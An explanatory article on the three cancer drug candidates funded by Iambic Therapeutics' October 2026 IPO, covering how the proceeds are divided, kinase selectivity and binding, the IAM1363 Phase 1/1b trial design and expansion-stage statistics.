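# The three cancer drug candidates funded by Iambic Therapeutics' 2026 IPO: IAM1363, IAM217 and IAM-C1

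## The three candidates and what the IPO money is meant to buy

Iambic Therapeutics, founded in San Diego in 2019, uses artificial intelligence to design drugs. Its backers include the chipmaker Nvidia, and it has no approved product. Its three leading candidates are small molecules, which are synthetic compounds small enough to enter cells and usually taken as a pill. On 14 October 2026 the company priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026), it sold 9,375,000 shares at $16 each, for $150 million before costs. Trading opened the next day.

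Most of that money is for three cancer drugs. Each is an inhibitor, a molecule that attaches to a protein and stops it working. IAM1363 blocks HER2, a growth-signal receptor on the cell surface that some tumours carry in excess or in mutated form. IAM217 blocks KIF18A, a motor protein that steadies chromosomes while a cell divides. IAM-C1 blocks CDK2 and CDK4, two of the enzymes that push a cell through its division cycle. The cancers in the table come from Iambic's *Pipeline*, the company's public list of programmes. The sums come from pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026), which drew on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

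| Candidate | Target | Cancers | Stage at the listing | IPO money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM1363 | HER2 | Breast, gastro-oesophageal and lung cancers with excess HER2; lung and other cancers with HER2 mutations | Phase 1/1b trial in patients | $75 million |
| IAM217 | KIF18A | Triple-negative breast cancer, ovarian cancer, other solid tumours | Request to start human testing reportedly filed | $15 million |
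| IAM-C1 | CDK2 and CDK4 | HR+/HER2- breast cancer; tumours with extra copies of the gene CCNE1 | Not yet in patients | $15 million |

HR+/HER2- breast cancer, the most common type, grows in response to hormones and does not have excess HER2. Triple-negative breast cancer has neither hormone receptors nor excess HER2, so it lacks the two most familiar drug targets. The CCNE1 gene encodes cyclin E1, a protein that activates CDK2, so a tumour with extra copies of the gene may depend heavily on CDK2.

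The three candidates are at different stages of development. Only IAM1363 had reached patients when the shares went on sale, although nexi.fund's *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026), an investor blog that cites the prospectus, counts "three clinical programs". The same blog is the only source reporting that Iambic applied to test IAM217 in people on 5 October, nine days before the pricing. IAM-C1's early stage is puzzling because the molecule dates from at least 2023. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Iambic on a private financing that year, described it then as one of two molecules the company had discovered to advance into the clinic, along with a HER2 inhibitor.

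### How the $150 million divides

Iambic filed its spending plan on 8 October, when it was offering the shares at $15 to $17. The final price was $16, the midpoint of that range, so the plan should hold for the amount the company raised. It assigns $75 million to midstage (Phase 2) development of IAM1363, $15 million each to take IAM217 and IAM-C1 through Phase 1/2 trials, and $20 million to the company's AI platform.

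Those four items come to $125 million. The other $25 million of the gross has to cover the costs of the offering first, and what remains can pay for salaries, rent and other research. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, commonly keep about 7% in a US listing of this size, which would be $10.5 million here, and lawyers and accountants also have to be paid. The banks also received an option on another 1.4 million shares, worth about $22 million at the final price if they exercised all of it. By any of these calculations, about half of what investors paid is meant for a single molecule.

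According to pharmaphorum, two existing investors, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, had signalled that they would buy around 40% of the offering, or about $60 million. Such signals are not binding, but if both followed through, Iambic needed only about $90 million from other investors.

The published valuations differ mostly because they use different share prices. nexi.fund valued the company at about $758 million at $16 a share, which implies roughly 47 million shares. At $17, the top of the range, the same count gives about $805 million, in line with the more than $800 million that pharmaphorum quoted before the pricing. Bell (2026) noted in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* that the shares stood near $24.50 by midday on 16 October. At that price, the company would be worth about $1.16 billion. Iambic had sold its shares at $16, so the rise brought no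 extra money to the drug programmes.

The rise is also not evidence about the drugs. Bell notes that shares in two earlier AI-focused drug developers fell steeply. Exscientia had lost roughly 80% of its debut price by the time it agreed to a sale in 2024, and Recursion, which listed at $18, was trading just under $4. He also notes that Iambic raised much less than many other biotechnology companies that listed during the year.

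How long the IPO money lasts depends partly on how much cash Iambic already had. Private investors had put $462 million into the company since 2019, according to *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (Wu, 2026). In November 2025, Iambic (2025) announced an oversubscribed private round of more than $100 million. Partnerships with larger drug companies, including AbbVie and Takeda, also bring in revenue. The spending plan ties the IPO money to phases of testing, but slow patient recruitment can lengthen a phase and raise its cost.

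### From a molecule in the laboratory to an approved drug

A programme begins with a target, usually a protein that a tumour depends on. Chemists make and test hundreds or thousands of molecules against it, then choose one as the development candidate. The molecule has to block the target at a low concentration without affecting most other proteins. It must also dissolve, pass through the gut wall, resist breakdown in the liver long enough to be useful, and be practical to manufacture by the kilogram. The choice is a compromise, because changing the structure to improve one of these properties often worsens another.

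Animal safety studies come next, normally in one rodent and one non-rodent species. Researchers raise the dose until it harms the animals. The results show which organs doctors should monitor in patients and are used to set the first human dose. Under one common rule for cancer drugs, patients start at a tenth of the dose that causes severe toxicity in 10% of rodents, provided the non-rodent species tolerates that smaller dose.

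The company then files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An IND contains the animal data, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the first trial. It takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a hold. An active IND therefore means that the FDA did not object to testing the drug in people, but it is not evidence that the drug works. If the date on nexi.fund is correct, the waiting period for IAM217 ended in early November 2026.

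In oncology, the first trial, Phase 1, usually enrols patients whose cancer has persisted despite standard treatments. Healthy volunteers are rare because many cancer drugs are too toxic to give them. The trial starts with dose escalation, and in the classic scheme three patients take a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, the doctors give three more patients the same dose. If two or more do, the doctors stop raising the dose and consider the level below to be the highest tolerable dose.

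Investigators then optimize the dose. For decades companies carried forward the highest tolerable dose, a habit from chemotherapy, where more drug generally killed more tumour. But an inhibitor may fully block its target at a lower dose, and a higher one would then add only side effects. The FDA now presses companies to compare at least two doses before they settle on one. The "1b" in Phase 1/1b refers to this later part of the trial, in which investigators treat larger groups and look for early signs of benefit. IAM1363 has reached this stage. Iambic (2025) announced in June of that year that dose escalation was complete, and it has since reported anti-tumour activity in some patients.

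Phase 2 tests whether the drug shrinks tumours often enough, in a defined kind of cancer, to justify a large trial. It may involve from several dozen to a couple of hundred patients. Companies often combine Phases 1 and 2 in a single protocol, called a Phase 1/2 trial, so that they can move from one to the other without setting up a new study. Iambic plans to do this for IAM217 and IAM-C1. Phase 3 then assigns hundreds of patients at random to the new drug or the best existing treatment, and measures how long they live or how long they go without their cancer getting worse. A company normally applies for approval only after Phase 3. Historically, roughly one in twenty cancer drugs that entered Phase 1 has been approved.

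The IPO money would take IAM1363 through the middle of this sequence and the other two drugs through its early stages, well short of the market. The plan doesn't include a Phase 3 trial for any of them. However, the FDA can grant a cancer drug accelerated approval if it shrinks tumours in a single Phase 2 trial with no comparison group, and require a confirming trial afterwards. It typically does this where patients have few alternatives. A good Phase 2 result in a narrow group of patients could in principle earn IAM1363 accelerated approval, and would more certainly make the next round of money easier to raise.

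### Potency, selectivity and the therapeutic window

Two of the three programmes target kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them. The phosphate comes from ATP, the cell's energy carrier, which sits in a pocket in the enzyme. CDK2 and CDK4 are kinases, and the part of HER2 inside the cell contains one. Most kinase inhibitors work by occupying the ATP pocket or the space next to it. Human cells contain some 500 kinases, and their pockets resemble one another because every working pocket has to hold ATP. A molecule that fits one kinase is therefore likely to fit related kinases too. KIF18A, the target of IAM217, is not a kinase, but chemists describe its inhibitors with the same measurements.

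The basic measurement is the IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves a target's activity. A low IC50 means a potent drug. Chemists usually give it in nanomolar (nM), billionths of a mole per litre. For a drug that binds one site and comes off again freely, a simple formula links the concentration C to the share of activity that remains:

activity remaining = 1 / (1 + C / IC50)

A drug concentration equal to the IC50 blocks half the activity. Blocking 90% takes nine times the IC50, and blocking 99% takes 99 times, or eleven times as much drug as blocking 90%.

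Selectivity is the IC50 for an unwanted target divided by the IC50 for the intended one. If a drug halves the activity of its target at 2 nM and that of a related protein at 200 nM, its selectivity is 200 / 2, or 100-fold. Whether 100-fold is enough depends on how completely the target has to be shut down, as the formula shows for a drug with an IC50 of 2 nM against its target:

| Selectivity | IC50 for the unwanted protein | Unwanted protein blocked when the target is 90% blocked | Unwanted protein blocked when the target is 99% blocked |
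|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20 nM | 47% | 91% |
| 100-fold | 200 nM | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 2,000 nM | 1% | 9% |

A drug with 100-fold selectivity appears to have little effect on the unwanted protein if blocking 90% of the target is enough. If the tumour survives that and doctors have to block 99%, the same drug also blocks half of the unwanted protein.

This arithmetic matters most for IAM1363. Its unwanted target is EGFR, a close relative of HER2, and blocking EGFR in healthy tissue causes rash and diarrhoea. Iambic reported more than 1,000-fold selectivity for HER2 over EGFR in its June 2025 announcement and more than 5,000-fold in October (Iambic, 2025). Both figures are lower limits, so they are consistent, and the difference between them matters less than it seems. A drug that blocks 99% of HER2 would, by the formula, block about 9% of EGFR at 1,000-fold selectivity and about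 2% at 5,000-fold.

A ratio of two IC50s is meaningful only if both come from matching tests, because an IC50 depends on test conditions such as the amount of ATP added and whether the test used purified protein or whole cells. Iambic also describes IAM1363 as irreversible, meaning it stays attached to HER2 once bound. The measured IC50 of such a drug falls the longer the drug and the protein are together, so the formula is only a rough guide.

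Patients need a drug with a therapeutic window, the range between the lowest dose that works and the highest dose they can tolerate. A drug that starts to shrink tumours at 100 mg a day and becomes intolerable above 400 mg has a fourfold window. If it needs 500 mg to work, it has no window, even if it was potent in laboratory tests. Better selectivity, which is also measured in the laboratory, widens the window when side effects come from an unwanted target, and this is Iambic's case for IAM1363. It doesn't help when side effects come from blocking the intended target in healthy tissue that needs it. For IAM217, Iambic instead argues that healthy dividing cells have little need for KIF18A, while tumour cells with unstable chromosomes cannot do without it.

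### Getting a drug into the brain

Breast and lung cancers often spread to the brain, which many drugs cannot reach. The cells that line the brain's blood vessels form a tight seal, the blood-brain barrier, and pumps in those cells push many foreign molecules back into the blood. A brain-penetrant drug crosses this barrier in amounts that can act on a tumour in the brain.

To measure how well a drug gets into the brain, pharmacologists divide the concentration of free drug in the brain by its concentration in the blood. Comparing total amounts would be misleading, because most of the drug in either place is stuck to proteins and fats and cannot reach its target. A ratio near 1 means that the drug enters the brain about as easily as it leaves, and a ratio far below 1 usually means that the pumps are sending much of it back into the blood.

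Suppose that blood and brain each hold 1,000 nM of a drug in total. In the blood 1% of it is free, or 10 nM, while in the fattier brain tissue only 0.2% is free, or 2 nM. The ratio that matters is free drug in the brain to free drug in the blood, which is 0.2 here even though the totals are equal. If the drug's IC50 is 2 nM, it blocks 83% of its target in a tumour elsewhere in the body and 50% in a tumour in the brain. The ratio alone doesn't determine whether a drug works in the brain, because a potent drug needs a lower free concentration than a weak one.

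Iambic claims that IAM1363 and IAM217 penetrate the brain, but does not claim this for IAM-C1. Its *Pipeline* supports the claim for IAM1363 with animal experiments on tumours inside the skull, but gives no free-drug ratio for either molecule. The ratio is hard to obtain in people because measuring it directly requires sampling fluid or tissue from the brain. Trials usually rely instead on the indirect evidence of whether tumours in the brain shrink.

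## IAM1363: how it blocks HER2

HER2 is one of four related receptors, along with EGFR, HER3 and HER4. Each spans the cell's outer membrane, with one part outside the cell and a kinase and a long tail inside. In the other three, a protein called a growth factor attaches to the outer part and opens it into a shape that can pair with a second receptor. Nobody has found a growth factor for HER2, but its outer part is always open, so it pairs readily with any of the other three that a growth factor has opened. *The History and Development of HER2 Inhibitors* (Xia, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes this pairing as the step HER2 needs before it can signal.

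Pairing pushes the two kinases together, which switches one of them on. The active kinase attaches phosphate groups to the tails, and other proteins bind to the phosphates and start two chains of signals. One chain, through the enzymes PI3K and AKT, helps the cell grow and survive. The other, through RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK, prompts it to divide. HER3 is HER2's most important partner in many tumours. HER3's tail has several docking sites for PI3K, but its own kinase barely works, so HER2's kinase phosphorylates those sites.

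In healthy tissue, the supply of growth factors limits this process. Tumours with amplification have extra copies of the HER2 gene, sometimes dozens, where a normal cell has two. Amplification usually causes overexpression, an excess of the HER2 protein, and the receptors become so crowded that they pair without any growth factor. Xia and colleagues put the share of tumours with excess HER2 at about 20% in breast and stomach cancer, 16% in the most common type of ovarian cancer and 1.3% in bowel cancer.

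A mutation can keep the kinase switched on even when the cell has a normal amount of HER2. Slides published by EMJ (2023) give mutation rates of 12–13% in bladder cancer, 4–8% in oesophageal cancer and 3–4% in breast cancer. In lung cancer the rate is about 2–4%, and most of the mutations are insertions in exon 20, a stretch of the gene that encodes part of the kinase. The most common insertion, YVMA, adds four amino acids beside a helix that controls whether the kinase is active. The extra length holds the helix in its active position and leaves less room in the pocket where drugs bind.

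Some tumours also make p95HER2, a shortened receptor that has lost most of its outer part but keeps its kinase. The antibody trastuzumab attaches to the outer part, close to the membrane, so it can't attach to p95HER2. Neither can trastuzumab deruxtecan, which uses the same antibody to carry chemotherapy into the tumour. A small molecule that enters the cell can still reach the kinase.

### Why earlier HER2 pills fell short

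Lapatinib, the first HER2 pill, reached the market in 2007. It and its successors neratinib, pyrotinib and tucatinib compete with ATP for the pocket in the kinase, according to *Approved Small-Molecule ATP-Competitive Kinases Drugs Containing Indole/Azaindole/Oxindole Scaffolds*. EGFR has a nearly identical pocket, and most of these drugs block it too. Canertinib, an experimental pill, is an extreme case because it blocks EGFR more strongly than HER2. *Small Molecule EGFR Inhibitors as Anti-Cancer Agents* gives its IC50 as 19 nM for HER2 and 0.8 nM for EGFR. By the simple formula for reversible drugs, a concentration that blocks 90% of HER2 would block more than 99% of EGFR, though this is only a rough estimate because canertinib binds irreversibly.

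The skin and the lining of the gut need EGFR to renew themselves, so patients may not tolerate enough of the drug to shut down HER2. According to a 2022 paper in *Nature Cancer* on lung cancer, most HER2 pills that had reached patients either blocked normal EGFR too strongly or were too weak against exon 20 mutants.

HER3 raises the required dose further. AKT normally suppresses HER3 production. When a drug blocks HER2, AKT activity falls, and the cell makes more HER3 and moves more of it to the surface. Any HER2 kinase that still works then has more HER3 to phosphorylate, and the growth signal can recover while the drug is still present.

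Suppose, as a simplification, that the signal is proportional to the amount of working HER2 multiplied by the amount of HER3. A drug that blocks 90% of HER2 cuts the signal to a tenth. If the cell then makes ten times as much HER3, the signal returns to its original level. Cutting it to a tenth again requires blocking 99% of HER2, which takes eleven times as much drug. At that dose, even a drug with 100-fold selectivity for HER2 over EGFR blocks half of EGFR. On its *Pipeline* page, Iambic attributes the limited success of earlier HER2 pills to a "compensatory mechanism" that requires a wider therapeutic window than they have. The company does not name the mechanism there, but the description fits HER3.

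Blocking all the receptors together can cause safety problems. Sym013, a mixture of six antibodies against EGFR, HER2 and HER3, worked against most of a panel of more than 100 cancer cell lines, including lines resistant to earlier drugs. But its trial ended early because the mixture was not safe enough, according to *HER3 in cancer*.

Other companies and laboratories have also tried to spare EGFR. Tucatinib, which the FDA approved in 2020, has little effect on it. Two newer molecules, JBJ-08-178-01 and zongertinib, bond permanently to HER2 while largely sparing EGFR. The developers of JBJ-08-178-01 described it in *A Novel HER2-Selective Kinase Inhibitor Is Effective in HER2 Mutant and Amplified* (2022). *Zongertinib (BI 1810631), an Irreversible HER2 TKI, Spares EGFR Signaling* (2025) describes zongertinib, which the FDA approved in August 2025 for lung cancer with HER2 mutations. Iambic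 presents IAM1363 as new because of the shape of the kinase it binds.

### Type I and type II binding

A kinase has two lobes, and ATP sits in the cleft between them. A flexible strand called the activation loop lies beside the cleft. Near the start of the loop are three amino acids, aspartate, phenylalanine and glycine, abbreviated DFG. A working kinase has the "DFG-in" shape, in which the aspartate points into the cleft and helps hold ATP in position. In the "DFG-out" shape, the aspartate and phenylalanine have swapped places. This swap stops the kinase from using ATP and opens a greasy pocket behind the ATP site.

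A type I inhibitor fits the ATP site of the active shape. A type II inhibitor occupies part of the same site and extends into the pocket behind it, which exists only in DFG-out. This keeps ATP out and holds the kinase in an inactive shape. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, is the best-known type II inhibitor. Lapatinib falls between the two types because it binds a kinase whose control helix has swung outward while the DFG group stays in place.

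In a poster at the April 2024 meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), Iambic's researchers reported that IAM1363 binds HER2 in the DFG-out shape and called it the only molecule known to do so. A March 2026 trade-press article, BioWorld's *Iambic’s IAM-1363 shows promise in HER2+ cancers*, similarly calls it the first reported type II HER2 inhibitor. Neither the poster's abstract nor the opening of the BioWorld article describes a crystal structure, which would be the most direct evidence of how the molecule binds.

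The shape could separate HER2 from EGFR even if the two pockets were identical, because a type II drug can bind only when the kinase has flipped. If a kinase spends a fraction *f* of its time in DFG-out, the drug's effective strength depends on that fraction:

effective binding constant = binding constant for the flipped shape / *f*

A lower binding constant means tighter binding. As a made-up example, suppose HER2 spends 1% of its time flipped and EGFR 0.01%. A molecule that binds both flipped kinases equally well would then bind HER2 100 times more tightly overall. Imatinib is a real precedent. It binds its leukaemia target ABL far more tightly than the related kinase SRC, although nearly the same amino acids line their pockets. Biochemists attribute the gap to differences in how easily the two kinases change shape, but have argued for years about which change matters most.

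Iambic (2024) attributes the selectivity of IAM1363 to a "unique binding mode", but its announcement includes no measurement of how often HER2 or EGFR flips. The explanation is plausible, but not the only possible one. A crystal structure of JBJ-08-178-01 bound to HER2 suggested that the compound's selectivity may come from contact with a single amino acid, serine 783, where EGFR has a cysteine. The selectivity of IAM1363 might also come from a difference of this kind.

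Lapatinib can bind only when the control helix swings outward, and an exon 20 insertion holds the helix inward. Type II drugs usually bind with the helix in, so the insertion does not necessarily block them. But a mutation that favours the active shape may also make the DFG flip rarer, which would weaken a type II drug. Only measurements can show which effect is larger. The 2024 abstract reports IC50s in the low nanomolar range in cells for normal HER2, p95HER2 and kinase mutants, but does not list a value for each mutant.

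### How a permanent bond changes the measurements

An irreversible inhibitor first settles into the pocket, which it can still leave. A reactive group on the drug then forms a chemical bond with the protein. Most irreversible HER2 drugs bond to cysteine 805, at the edge of the ATP pocket. Iambic does not specify the site for IAM1363 in its announcements, but cysteine 805 is the obvious candidate.

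Two constants describe the process. *K*I is the drug concentration at which bonding runs at half its top speed, so a low *K*I generally reflects a good fit in the first step. The other constant, *k*inact, is that top speed, which the drug approaches when it fills every pocket. At a concentration C, the rate at which working receptors disappear is:

rate = *k*inact × C / (*K*I + C)

When C is well below *K*I, the rate is close to C multiplied by *k*inact/*K*I. Chemists therefore compare irreversible drugs by that ratio, and a higher ratio means a more efficient drug.

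At 10 nM, a drug with a *K*I of 100 nM and a *k*inact of 0.001 per second would disable about 28% of the receptors in one hour and 93% in eight, if the cell made no new ones. An IC50 for IAM1363 therefore means little unless the length of the test is also given.

The permanent bond also extends the drug's effect. A disabled receptor never recovers, so signalling returns only as fast as the cell makes new HER2, and the drug's blood level can fall between daily doses without signalling resuming at once. But the bond alone does not make a drug selective for HER2, because EGFR has a matching cysteine at position 797. *AST1306, A Novel Irreversible Inhibitor of the Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor* reports that AST1306, an experimental drug that most likely bonds to both cysteines, blocks the two kinases about equally. A selective drug has to fit EGFR poorly in the first step or hold its reactive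 group too far from EGFR's cysteine. The right measure of selectivity is *k*inact/*K*I for HER2 divided by *k*inact/*K*I for EGFR, but Iambic's announcements give neither value.

### Results in cells and mice

Iambic first presented the molecule in April 2023, when the company was called Entos and the drug was called ENT-H1. Iambic (2023) announced that the drug blocked all known cancer-causing forms of HER2, including exon 20 mutants, and repeatedly outperformed existing pills and antibody-drug conjugates in animals. The announcement contained no doses or tumour measurements.

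For the 2024 AACR poster, Lana Kulyk and other Iambic researchers used xenografts, which are tumours grown in mice from human cancer cells, and chose several that resist existing HER2 drugs.

| Tumour in the mouse | Why it is hard to treat | Effect of IAM1363 |
|---|---|---|
| p95HER2 model | HER2 lacks the part that antibodies hold | Significant shrinkage at 100 mg/kg, including complete responses |
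| HCC1954 (breast) and SKOV3 (ovarian) | Extra HER2 gene copies with high EGFR | Robust shrinkage |
| HCC827 (lung) | Moderate HER2 with high EGFR and MET, another growth receptor | Shrinkage |
| KYSE410 (oesophageal) | Extra HER2 gene copies with a KRAS mutation | Shrinkage that depended on the dose |

The abstract gives a dose and names the comparison drugs only for the p95HER2 experiment. Tucatinib at its highest tolerable dose at best stopped the tumours growing, and trastuzumab deruxtecan had a marginal effect. Trastuzumab deruxtecan was likely to do badly because it is an antibody drug and these tumours lack the site it attaches to. The comparison with tucatinib is more informative because tucatinib, like IAM1363, does not need that site. IAM1363 outperformed it at a dose that, according to the researchers, was well below the highest that mice can tolerate. By the usual conversion for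 body size, 100 mg/kg in a mouse corresponds to roughly 490 mg a day in a 60 kg person, and patients in the trial have taken 960 mg or more.

HCC827 is a less obvious choice for testing a HER2 drug, because the line carries an activating EGFR mutation and is highly sensitive to EGFR inhibitors. If IAM1363 shrank these tumours, it may have done so partly by blocking the mutant EGFR, which makes this model weaker evidence of what blocking HER2 alone can do. That would still be consistent with the claim that IAM1363 spares normal EGFR, since several lung cancer drugs block mutant EGFR more strongly than the normal form.

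The KYSE410 line carries a KRAS mutation, G12C, that leaves KRAS able to switch itself off and still dependent on signals from upstream to switch back on. A HER2 drug could therefore work in such a tumour, even though KRAS belongs to the RAS group, which lies downstream of HER2, and a mutation there might be expected to keep the growth signal running whatever happens at the receptor. The KYSE410 result is little evidence of how the drug would affect cancers with other KRAS mutations.

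In September 2025 Iambic presented its lung cancer data at the World Conference on Lung Cancer in Barcelona. Iambic (2025) announced that IAM1363 significantly shrank tumours across a panel with HER2 amplification or mutation, and had a stronger effect than approved therapies. BioWorld's *IAM-1363 outperforms standards in HER2+ NSCLC models* (2025) adds that the drug also stopped both kinds of lung cancer cell from multiplying in the laboratory. Neither account gives the size of the effect, the number of animals or the doses of the comparison drugs. The doses matter because a comparison drug can look weak if researchers give too little of it.

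### Tumours in the brain and build-up of the drug

About half of patients with metastatic lung cancer and a HER2 mutation develop tumours in the brain, according to *NVL-330, a selective HER2 tyrosine kinase inhibitor*, an abstract for a trial of a competing drug. To test drugs against such tumours, researchers place human cancer cells inside a mouse's skull, treat the animal, and track tumour growth and survival. Iambic reported in 2023 that IAM1363 outperformed tucatinib and trastuzumab deruxtecan in one such mouse model, and in 2025 that it prolonged survival in an intracranial model of brain metastasis.

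These experiments are encouraging, but they don't establish whether the drug crosses a healthy blood-brain barrier. A growing tumour makes nearby blood vessels leak, and the injection used to implant the tumour cells can do the same. A drug may therefore reach a large tumour but miss small clusters of cells behind an intact barrier. Iambic also reported "high brain penetrance" from direct measurements in 2023, but gave no free-drug ratio to compare with tucatinib's.

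Iambic also makes the unusual claim that IAM1363 builds up in tumours. According to the 2024 abstract, the drug was consistently enriched in xenografts with moderate to high HER2 levels and in those with activating HER2 mutations. The 2025 lung cancer announcement describes the same effect in an exon 20 model, with the drug lasting longer in the tumour than elsewhere. Iambic argues that this buildup helps the drug block HER2 more effectively in the tumour while limiting side effects in the rest of the body.

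Binding to HER2 could itself cause some of the build-up. A strongly amplified cancer cell may carry around two million HER2 molecules, which is a concentration of about 1,700 nM in a cell with a volume of two trillionths of a litre. If one drug molecule sat on each receptor, the tumour would hold far more drug than blood with a free concentration of 10 nM. The enrichment would then confirm that the drug had reached its target, but there would be no extra free drug to block any remaining receptors. Standard extraction methods discard protein, and with it any drug that has bonded permanently, so enrichment measured that way would need another explanation. Iambic doesn't describe its method in its announcements.

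### What the selectivity figures measure

Iambic has disclosed little about the tests behind its two selectivity figures.

| Where Iambic gave the figure | Selectivity over EGFR | What Iambic disclosed about the test |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 announcement | More than 1,000-fold | Nothing |
| March 2024 announcement | More than 1,000-fold | Nothing; credited to binding mode and an effect in tumours |
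| Announcement on dose escalation | More than 1,000-fold | "Preclinical studies" |
| September and October 2025 announcements | More than 5,000-fold | Nothing |
| *Pipeline* web page | More than 1,000-fold | "In vivo", against normal EGFR |

None of these statements identifies the assay. The higher figure may come from tests on purified proteins or cells, where ratios this large are easiest to obtain. Laboratories often test concentrations only up to 10,000 nM. If EGFR is still more than half active at that concentration, its IC50 is known only to be above 10,000 nM. A HER2 IC50 of 2 nM would then give a ratio of "more than 5,000-fold", and one of 10 nM would give "more than 1,000-fold". Both IC50s fit the low nanomolar range that Iambic reported, but this explanation of the company's figures is a guess.

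"In vivo" should mean a measurement in living animals. Researchers could compare the drug level that halves HER2 phosphorylation in a tumour with the level that halves EGFR phosphorylation in skin. The ratio would depend on whether they measured the drug in the blood or in the tumour, because build-up in the tumour could inflate it. Such build-up could not affect a ratio from purified proteins. The March 2024 announcement gives some reason to suspect that build-up inflated the reported ratio, since Iambic attributed the selectivity to "tumor enhancement" as well as to the binding mode.

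The difference between 1,000-fold and 5,000-fold selectivity matters if doctors have to block nearly all of HER2 because of HER3. By the formula for reversible drugs, a drug that blocks 99.9% of HER2 also blocks half of EGFR if its selectivity is 1,000-fold, and about 17% if it is 5,000-fold. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry, *HER2 inhibitor IAM1363*, describes the drug as not inhibiting EGFR at all, but Iambic has claimed a high ratio, which still allows some inhibition at a high enough dose.

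All the experimental results described here come from Iambic, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a test of the molecule. The reference works add little independent support. Genomenon's *IAM1363*, an entry in a curated cancer database, bases its description on one abstract from the 2023 AACR meeting. Outside laboratories could now test the compound, because the chemical supplier TargetMol lists it for laboratory use. TargetMol's catalogue page, *IAM1363*, gives a price of $1,160 for 25 mg, with delivery in eight to ten weeks. That amount would dose one 20-gram mouse for about 12 days at the level used in the p95HER2 experiment, but it is more than enough to measure *k*inact/*K*I against both HER2 and EGFR.

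## What the first trial of IAM1363 has shown

Iambic presented its first results from patients in October 2025, at the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress in Berlin. Among people who took at least 960 mg of IAM1363 once a day, Iambic (2025) announced partial responses, meaning substantial tumour shrinkage, in 5 of the 18 with measurable tumours outside the brain (28%) and 1 of the 3 with measurable tumours inside it (33%). These results are more than a year old and the trial has continued to enrol, so the company almost certainly has data on many more people now.

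### Four parts and 383 planned patients

The trial is registered as NCT06253871. Mount Sinai's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, a New York hospital group's recruitment page, gives a start date of 25 March 2024 and an end date of 1 March 2028. Iambic (2024) announced on 27 March that the first patient had taken the drug. The trial has no placebo or comparison drug, so patients and doctors know that every participant takes IAM1363.

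The trial has grown since it began. In October 2025, its registry entry, as reproduced in the National Brain Tumor Society's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, listed three parts and 12 sites, all in the United States. By April 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy, under the same title, listed a fourth part, 48 locations and a target of 383 patients. Sites in the European Union had opened by October 2025, and a UK ethics committee approved the trial that month.

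The most detailed public account of the trial's design came from its UK approval. The Health Research Authority's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in Participants with Advanced Cancers* gives a total of 243 patients across the first three parts of the trial.

| Part | Purpose | Planned patients | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose escalation | Find the highest tolerable dose | About 126 | People with any advanced cancer that has a HER2 alteration |
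| 2. Dose optimization | Compare two doses | About 40 | Mainly people with HER2 kinase mutations, or with HER2-positive cancer that has spread to the brain |
| 3. Dose expansion | Measure the response rate at the chosen dose | Up to 77, in three groups | People with specific types of cancer |
| 4. Combinations | Test IAM1363 with other cancer drugs | Four groups, sizes not published | Depends on the partner drug |

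If Iambic has not changed the first three parts, the other 140 places are for the combinations, or about 35 in each group. The 28% figure is based on 18 patients, less than 5% of the number the company now plans to treat.

Participants must be adults whose cancer has worsened after their last drug treatment, or who could not tolerate that treatment. They must be fit enough for at least light work, which makes them healthier than many people with cancer this advanced. People with tumours in the brain can join unless they need surgery or radiation there immediately. Participants' hearts must pump out at least 50% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Doctors check this because heart muscle also relies on HER2, and the antibody trastuzumab can weaken that muscle.

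The 2026 registry copy adds a rule that was not in the October 2025 copy. It excludes most people who have had interstitial lung disease, an inflammation of the lung tissue, unless an infection caused it. The registry does not include a reason for the change. Trastuzumab deruxtecan sometimes causes this inflammation, so Iambic may be planning to combine it with IAM1363. Iambic may also have added the rule as a general precaution, or because a participant developed the condition.

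In November 2026 Iambic still described the drug as being in Phase 1/1b.

### Choosing between two doses

Dose escalation took about 14 months and ended in June 2025. Iambic took forward two doses that it described as "well-tolerated" but did not name (Iambic, 2025). This part of the trial had places for 126 patients, far more than simple escalation needs. Under the classic scheme, each dose level takes at most six patients, so 126 would be enough for 21 levels. Iambic probably wanted room to treat extra patients at doses already shown to be tolerable, and to try the capsules both once and twice a day, as the 2025 registry copy allowed.

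A committee of the trial's doctors and company representatives chose the two doses for Part 2. The trial randomly assigns each patient to one of them, with at least 20 patients per dose. Iambic also opened this part to people with HER2-amplified lung cancer, a group absent from the UK summary.

Twenty patients are enough to reveal common problems. If a side effect occurs in one patient in ten, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one case. But groups this small can't reliably separate two similar doses. If 6 of 20 patients had severe diarrhoea at the lower dose and 10 of 20 at the higher one, chance could easily explain the difference. In line with this limit, the Health Research Authority summary states that the investigators will compare the doses "qualitatively" and did not formally calculate how many patients they needed.

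### When an expansion group stops early

In Part 3, each group of patients has one kind of cancer and follows a Simon two-stage design, which ends the test early if too few of the first patients respond. Before starting, the investigators choose a response rate that would be too low to pursue and a higher one that they would not want to miss. Suppose they choose 10% and 30%. One standard design for those rates has these steps:

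1. Treat 15 patients, and stop if none or only one responds.
2. If two or more respond, treat another 10, for 25 in total.
3. Take the drug forward if at least six of the 25 respond.

A drug with a true response rate of 10% would stop at the first stage 55% of the time and pass the whole test only about 3% of the time. A drug with a 30% rate would pass about 80% of the time. Iambic uses the "minimax" version of the design, which keeps the maximum number of patients as low as possible. The main alternative for the same two rates has its first check after 10 patients. On average, it stops testing an ineffective drug sooner, but it may need 29 patients to finish.

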